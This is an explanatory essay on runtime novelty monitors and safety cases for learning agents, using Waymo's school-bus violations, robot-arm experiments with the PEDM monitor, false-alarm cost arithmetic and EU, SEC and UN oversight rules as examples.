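Testing had also been inconclusive. In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A short test can easily miss a rare fault. A car that fails at one stop in 100 has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 stops without a failure.

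In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. In the district's figures up to mid-January, most violations came before that date, so the regulator is presumably counting later incidents, other cities or both. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The regulator and Waymo could both be right if the original fix was inadequate and later ones worked. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, so several months of school without a citation there would be good evidence of improvement.

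Waymo's best argument for staying on the road is that human drivers illegally pass school buses too. Its Safety Board looked at how often they do, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. We can't tell from these totals whether Waymo's cars were worse than the drivers around them without knowing how often the cars meet school buses. But a company that has found a specific fault shared by its whole fleet can address it in a way that a city can't with thousands of separate drivers.

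Koopman suggested using safety drivers, a middle course between a full suspension and carrying on as before. With them in its Austin cars during school hours, Waymo could also have tested the fix. If violations, including those the safety drivers prevented, had continued at 1.5 a week, the chance of two weeks without one would have been about 5%, so two clean weeks would have been reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen. A violation in the first few days would have shown that the fix was incomplete, and a safety driver would have been there to brake.

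## Does a monitor make deployment safe enough?

Before a company deploys an agent, or restarts one after a halt, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence tied together by a structured chain of arguments. The safety case needs approval before deployment and updates for as long as the system runs.

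A safety case that relies on a monitor to deal with unannounced changes needs five premises:

1. Dangerous changes will occur that training did not cover.
2. The monitor will detect them.
3. Its alarms will come early enough to prevent the harm.
4. The fallback is safer than letting the agent continue.
5. False alarms cost less than the harm the monitor prevents.

A monitor and its fallback can fail to prevent many accidents even when each step usually works. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of dangerous changes, 80% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback then prevents the accident 90% of the time. The system would prevent 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of the accidents.

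There is good evidence that dangerous changes will occur. Road crews close lanes, hospitals change their blood tests and dealers withdraw from markets, and no developer can include every such change in training. The rate of dangerous changes is much harder to estimate. To be 95% confident that it is below one per 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a dangerous change. It also has to assume that the future will resemble those 3,000 hours, which is hard to justify when the environment can change without warning.

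### What counts as unknown

Whether a monitor detects a change depends on what its designer treats as unknown. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions of "unknown" and separates three reasons why a situation may be unknown to an agent. The environment may have changed, the agent may have explored too little of it, or training may have failed to teach the agent something it did encounter. More testing in the training environment could reveal poor exploration or poor learning, but not a change that has yet to happen.

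The strictest definition treats every situation the agent did not meet in training as unknown. This allows firm claims about how the agent will behave in known situations, but it leaves almost no known situations. A warehouse robot's monitor would raise an alarm whenever a box stood even a centimetre from the nearest position seen in training. A usable monitor therefore needs some measure of how similar a new situation is to those in training.

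| What the designer compares | A situation is unknown if | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | The readings are far from any in training | Ignores how one state leads to the next |
| Trajectories | The whole sequence of states and actions is far from any in training | A familiar movement in a new place can look stranger than a new movement in a familiar place |
| Dynamics | A model of the training environment predicts the next state badly | The model may be hard to learn |
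| Context | A setting such as friction has changed | Someone has to decide which settings matter |
| Meaning | It contains a new kind of object or event | No general method can measure this |
| Future reward | The agent can expect a different return | The reward is seldom available after deployment |

A monitor built on one of these definitions can miss a change that another would detect. If a box starts near the edge of a table, a monitor that compares single states should detect the unusual position, while one that models the dynamics may still predict every movement correctly and so miss the change. If the box is unusually heavy, the monitor that models the dynamics is more likely to detect it.

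### Working backwards from the accident

Haider and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. They counted a drop as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table. In 100 normal runs, the trained policy succeeded 99 times and never dropped the box dangerously. They then changed the task in five ways and ran the same policy 100 times with each change.

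Researchers usually score monitors on how well they distinguish steps in a changed environment from normal ones, whether or not an accident follows. Haider and colleagues also measured how late an alarm could come and still prevent each dangerous drop. They replayed the run from the same starting point and froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until the drop no longer happened. On average, the last useful moment for an alarm was between 10 and 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change.

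The table shows the results for PEDM, the ensemble of transition models that some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier. The last two columns convert the published rates into numbers of runs.

| Change | Runs with a dangerous drop (of 100) | Drops that freezing could prevent | Drops with an alarm in time | Runs without a drop that had an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
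| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

PEDM did very well with the large box and poorly with the heavy one. The arm's sensors measure positions and movements but not weight, so their readings look normal until the arm starts to handle the heavy box. The policy still delivered that box in 82 of 100 runs, but it dropped the box in at least 12 of those, so an operator who counted only deliveries would have missed much of the danger.

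The operator could not have used AUROC to predict how often each monitor would raise the alarm in time either. For the heavy box, PEDM scored 0.78 and a simple comparison with the nearest training state scored 0.76, but PEDM raised the alarm in time for 13 drops and the simple comparison for only three.

Even with a perfect monitor, the fallback of freezing the arm could have prevented only 151 of the 198 dangerous drops. It helped least when the box moved by itself, presumably because the box could slide off the table whatever the arm did. A fallback that lowered or blocked the box might have done better, but its designer would have had to anticipate that kind of change.

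Haider and colleagues conclude that these monitors are sensitive but not specific, because they raise so many alarms in runs that end well. This is a little harsh for the large box, where about half of the runs ended in a dangerous drop. Nobody could know beforehand which half, so stopping them all would have been sensible. The criticism is fairer for the box near the edge of the table, where PEDM would have interrupted 46 harmless runs to catch nine drops.

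Some of the timely alarms may have been luck, because the threshold let 1% of normal steps trigger an alarm and any alarm before the deadline counted as a success. The results also come from only one simulated task, with five changes that the researchers chose.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The basic limitation of novelty monitors is that they measure how unfamiliar a situation is, while a safety case is about harm. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A building with black ceilings may be very unfamiliar to its neural network, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with the task. Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" and "unsafe" as the same thing when they evaluate monitors.

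A monitor that detects only unfamiliar situations will miss failures in familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) used knowledge of which dataset each image came from to simulate a perfect monitor, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. The paper tested this monitor with two neural networks that classify images, each on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. In most cases the monitor missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The monitor also rejected many unfamiliar images that the network had classified correctly. The 7% figure doesn't carry over to a robot or a trading agent, but their policies can fail in familiar conditions too.

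One response is to use several monitors that check different things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds and illustrates them with a vision system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft is within the conditions that engineers specified for the system, such as its position and the weather. The second checks whether the image resembles the training images. The third checks for signs that the network is about to make an error, whether or not the image is familiar. A warehouse robot could have one monitor that weighs each load, another that compares the robot's movements with a world model's predictions, and a third that is a network trained to predict failures from the policy's actions.

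Since 2024, reinforcement learning research has improved how monitors are measured more than it has shown whether their alarms come early enough to prevent accidents. Prashant and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier studies had not agreed on what "out-of-distribution" means for an agent. The 2026 benchmarks by Mittag and colleagues correct for drift in a monitor's scores and report the delay between the fault and the alarm. But an alarm 12 steps after a fault may leave plenty of time to act or come too late, depending on when the accident would have happened.

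Mittag and colleagues write that alarms cannot guarantee safety. They also warn that developers may tune new monitors to their published collection of faults, and they recommend testing on kinds of fault that the developers have not seen. A safety case should probably include such a test, because a monitor's results on published faults are weak evidence of how it will handle a change that nobody anticipated.

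### What a monitor saves and what it costs

Even an imperfect monitor may be worth having. Its value per hour is

$$V = d\,r\,B - f\,c$$

where $d$ is the chance of detecting a dangerous change, $r$ the number of such changes per hour, $B$ the harm avoided per detection, $f$ the number of false alarms per hour and $c$ the cost of each.

Suppose one dangerous change occurs every 1,000 hours on average, the monitor detects 90% of them, and each detection avoids $50,000 of harm. The monitor then avoids an average of 0.9 × 0.001 × $50,000 = $45 of harm an hour. If each false alarm costs $200 in lost work and staff time, whether the monitor saves money overall depends on how often false alarms occur.

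| False alarms | Harm avoided per hour | Cost of false alarms per hour | Net value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | $45 | $20 | $25 |
| One in 4.4 hours | $45 | $45 | $0 |
| One in 2 hours | $45 | $100 | −$55 |

The harm avoided is easy to overestimate because an alarm that comes too late prevents no harm. If the monitor raised an alarm in time for only 13 of 30 dangerous changes, as PEDM did with the heavy box, it would save about $22 an hour. With one false alarm every ten hours, it would barely pay for itself.

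Making the response to an alarm cheaper can help more than improving the monitor. If an alarm only makes the robot drive slowly for ten seconds, a false alarm might cost ten cents, and one every minute would cost $6 an hour. Slowing down prevents less harm than stopping, so it works best as a first response, followed by a full stop if the evidence gets stronger.

The calculation also depends on whose costs are counted. The company pays for false alarms, but much of the harm falls on other people. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, then even at the lowest false alarm rate in the table, the monitor saves the company $9 an hour and costs it $20. The company would save money by switching the monitor off, even though its total benefits exceed its total costs. This is one reason to have outside rules instead of relying on the company's own calculation.

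A positive result shows only that the monitor is better than no monitor. Suppose 100 robots each work 5,000 hours a year and meet one dangerous change per 1,000 hours. Together they meet 500 dangerous changes a year, and a monitor that detects 90% of them misses 50. That may be acceptable if each miss breaks a crate, but not if each one injures a person. Haider and colleagues therefore build on ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard under which developers set a limit on the remaining risk for each safety goal. To meet such a limit, a developer has to count the harm the monitor fails to prevent, however much money the monitor saves.

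### Can other measures replace the monitor?

Developers can also make an agent safer without detecting novelty at all.

Developers can train the policy on more varied conditions by changing the simulator's loads, friction, lighting and delays from run to run, so that it learns to cope with the whole range. The argument for this is strong, because a policy that can already handle a change needs no alarm, fallback or person to step in, and so avoids detection delays and false alarms.

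Training on varied conditions protects an agent only within the range of those conditions. The warehouse robot's original policy starts to brake 0.75 metres before an obstacle. Suppose developers retrain it with loads that can halve its deceleration, and it learns to start braking 1.5 metres ahead. If a still heavier load cuts the deceleration to a third of the original, or 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop and overruns by 0.75 metres. The original policy would overrun by the same distance with the more common load that halves the deceleration. Retraining also has a drawback on ordinary days, because a robot that can't sense its load has to brake early even when it is empty.

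Varied training can't prepare an agent for a kind of change that nobody thought to include. It may also make a monitor trained on the same runs less sensitive, so that it might classify a failing brake as normal, as a monitor recalibrated on a slippery floor might.

Hard limits, such as a speed cap or a maximum position size, are another option. They work the same way whatever has changed, and engineers can test them without predicting the change. The Knight Capital case is a strong argument for them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, lists the controls that Knight lacked, including a simple comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. That check requires no model of normal markets, because a router should never send out far more shares than customers ordered.

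For a learned policy, it matters how strict the limit is. Haider and colleagues use a classification with three levels. Let $c_t$ be a cost at step $t$, such as how close a robot comes to a person, and $d$ the limit. The three levels, from weakest to strongest, are

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d, \qquad \Pr(c_t \le d) \ge p, \qquad c_t \le d \ \text{ at every step}$$

The weakest safety guarantee limits only the average total penalty for unsafe behavior, so a robot can meet it despite one very close approach if many other runs are careful. According to Haider and colleagues, most safe reinforcement learning methods aim for this level, and stronger guarantees have so far worked only in relatively simple problems. They also object that researchers test nearly all of these methods, including the "shields" that block or correct an agent's unsafe actions, in the environment used for training.

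Hard limits also miss harm that happens within them. A robot below its speed limit can still hit someone if its brakes are weak, and a dosing aid can recommend a dose that is permitted but wrong for the patient. A trading agent can lose a little money every day without reaching its daily limit.

A company can also limit how an agent may be used. It can keep robots out of areas where people walk, or robotaxis off flooded roads. Such limits prevent many unfamiliar situations and reduce the harm from those that still arise. People can also understand and check the limits more easily than a neural network. They are probably the best place to start with a new system.

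Restricting an agent to permitted conditions still requires someone to notice when it has left them. A ban on driving through floods, for example, requires a way to detect floods. Changes also happen within the permitted conditions, as when a warehouse customer starts sending heavier boxes. The restriction also has a constant downside, because limiting a system to its specified domain prevents it from working in new places, as Hodge and colleagues note, and working in new places may be why a company wanted a learning agent.

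The table applies the three measures to changes described earlier.

| Change | Varied training | Hard limits | Narrower use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes arrive twice as heavy | Helps if training included such loads | Help if engineers set the speed limit for such loads | Helps if someone weighs the boxes |
| A large dealer leaves the market | Helps if the simulator included thin markets | Cap the loss but don't prevent it | Helps if the agent trades only shares with many dealers |
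| A hospital starts treatment before the first blood test | Helps only if developers thought of it | Block extreme doses but not plausible wrong ones | Helps if staff know that the new protocol is not a permitted use |

None of these measures replaces the others, but each affects how much a monitor is worth. If varied training removes four-fifths of the dangerous changes in the cost example, the monitor saves $9 an hour instead of $45. With one false alarm every ten hours, it then costs more than it saves unless each detection avoids more than about $111,000 of harm. Detections could avoid that much, because the remaining changes are likely to be the strangest. Still, it makes sense to add the cheap and predictable protections first, then work out whether the remaining risk justifies a monitor that often interrupts the work.

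### How a monitor fits into a safety case

Hodge and colleagues describe a role for out-of-distribution detection at every stage of development, not only in a monitor running beside the agent.

| Stage | What detection contributes |
|---|---|
| Specification | A measurable target, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate |
| Data collection | A search for gaps, stray examples and wrong labels in the training data |
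| Training and verification | A search for conditions that the model has not learned, which can also decide whether it is ready for release |
| Operation | Alarms about single anomalies, lasting shifts and new scenarios, which can trigger a fallback, retraining or a revision of the safety case |

The early stages matter because a situation can be unfamiliar for several reasons, which need different remedies. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain the developers specified, so the remedy is to keep the car in Europe or extend the specification. A rare European sign lies inside the domain but appears in few training images, so the developers need more data. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign that the data did cover, in which case they need to change the model or its training. Finding the last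 two problems before release is much safer than finding them through an alarm on the road.

The safety case then has to justify confidence in its own reasoning. Haider and colleagues divide this justification into three parts. The developers need to understand which kinds of unknown situation could arise, provide valid evidence that the monitor detects them, and show that the monitor's threshold and the fallback together reduce accidents. A high AUROC supports the claim about detection, but it can't show that the developers considered the right changes or that stopping would help.

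Hodge and colleagues write that a detector that is right 99% of the time may still not be safe, because the remaining 1% can include serious hazards. They want evidence about the whole system, not just the learned component. They also find that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report its worst-case time. A safety case for a robot needs the worst-case time, because a detector that is usually fast may be slow when a quick alarm is needed.

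### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A switch that cuts the power to a walking robot and lets it fall might not meet this requirement.

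These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. For AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, which could include a dosing aid sold as a medical device, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

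The same regulation moves machinery, including most warehouse robots, out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

If a company has sold even one unit of a system before the new rules apply, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. An agent may need retraining after every lasting change in its environment. If retraining counts as a significant change, the exemption gives companies a reason to delay retraining.

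The regulation also revises the definition of a safety component to include any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A learned monitor that halts a robot to protect people seems to fit this definition, so in some products the monitor itself could be subject to the high-risk rules.

Trading firms already have more specific duties. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every market it uses. ESMA (2017), the EU's financial markets regulator, calls this ability essential, particularly when an algorithm behaves unexpectedly. The British regulator's copy of the same rules, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also requires the firm to monitor its algorithms in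 real time for signs of disorderly trading.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule took effect in 2011, a year before Knight Capital's losses, so it did not ensure that the firm had working controls. The SEC's first enforcement action under the rule was against Knight. WilmerHale notes that the SEC also faulted the firm for having no controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally. This criticism comes close to requiring a monitor, although a limit on positions or order rates might satisfy it without any test for novelty.

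Rules for automated vehicles deal mainly with what happens when a car can't continue. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays ready to take over. The car must detect when it can no longer drive itself safely and ask the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. This works only if the car detects the problem, and the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes often did not.

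A robotaxi has no driver to ask for help. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal regulator deals with defects largely through recalls. Waymo's recalls over construction zones, flooded roads and school buses all came after its cars had made the mistakes in question on public roads.
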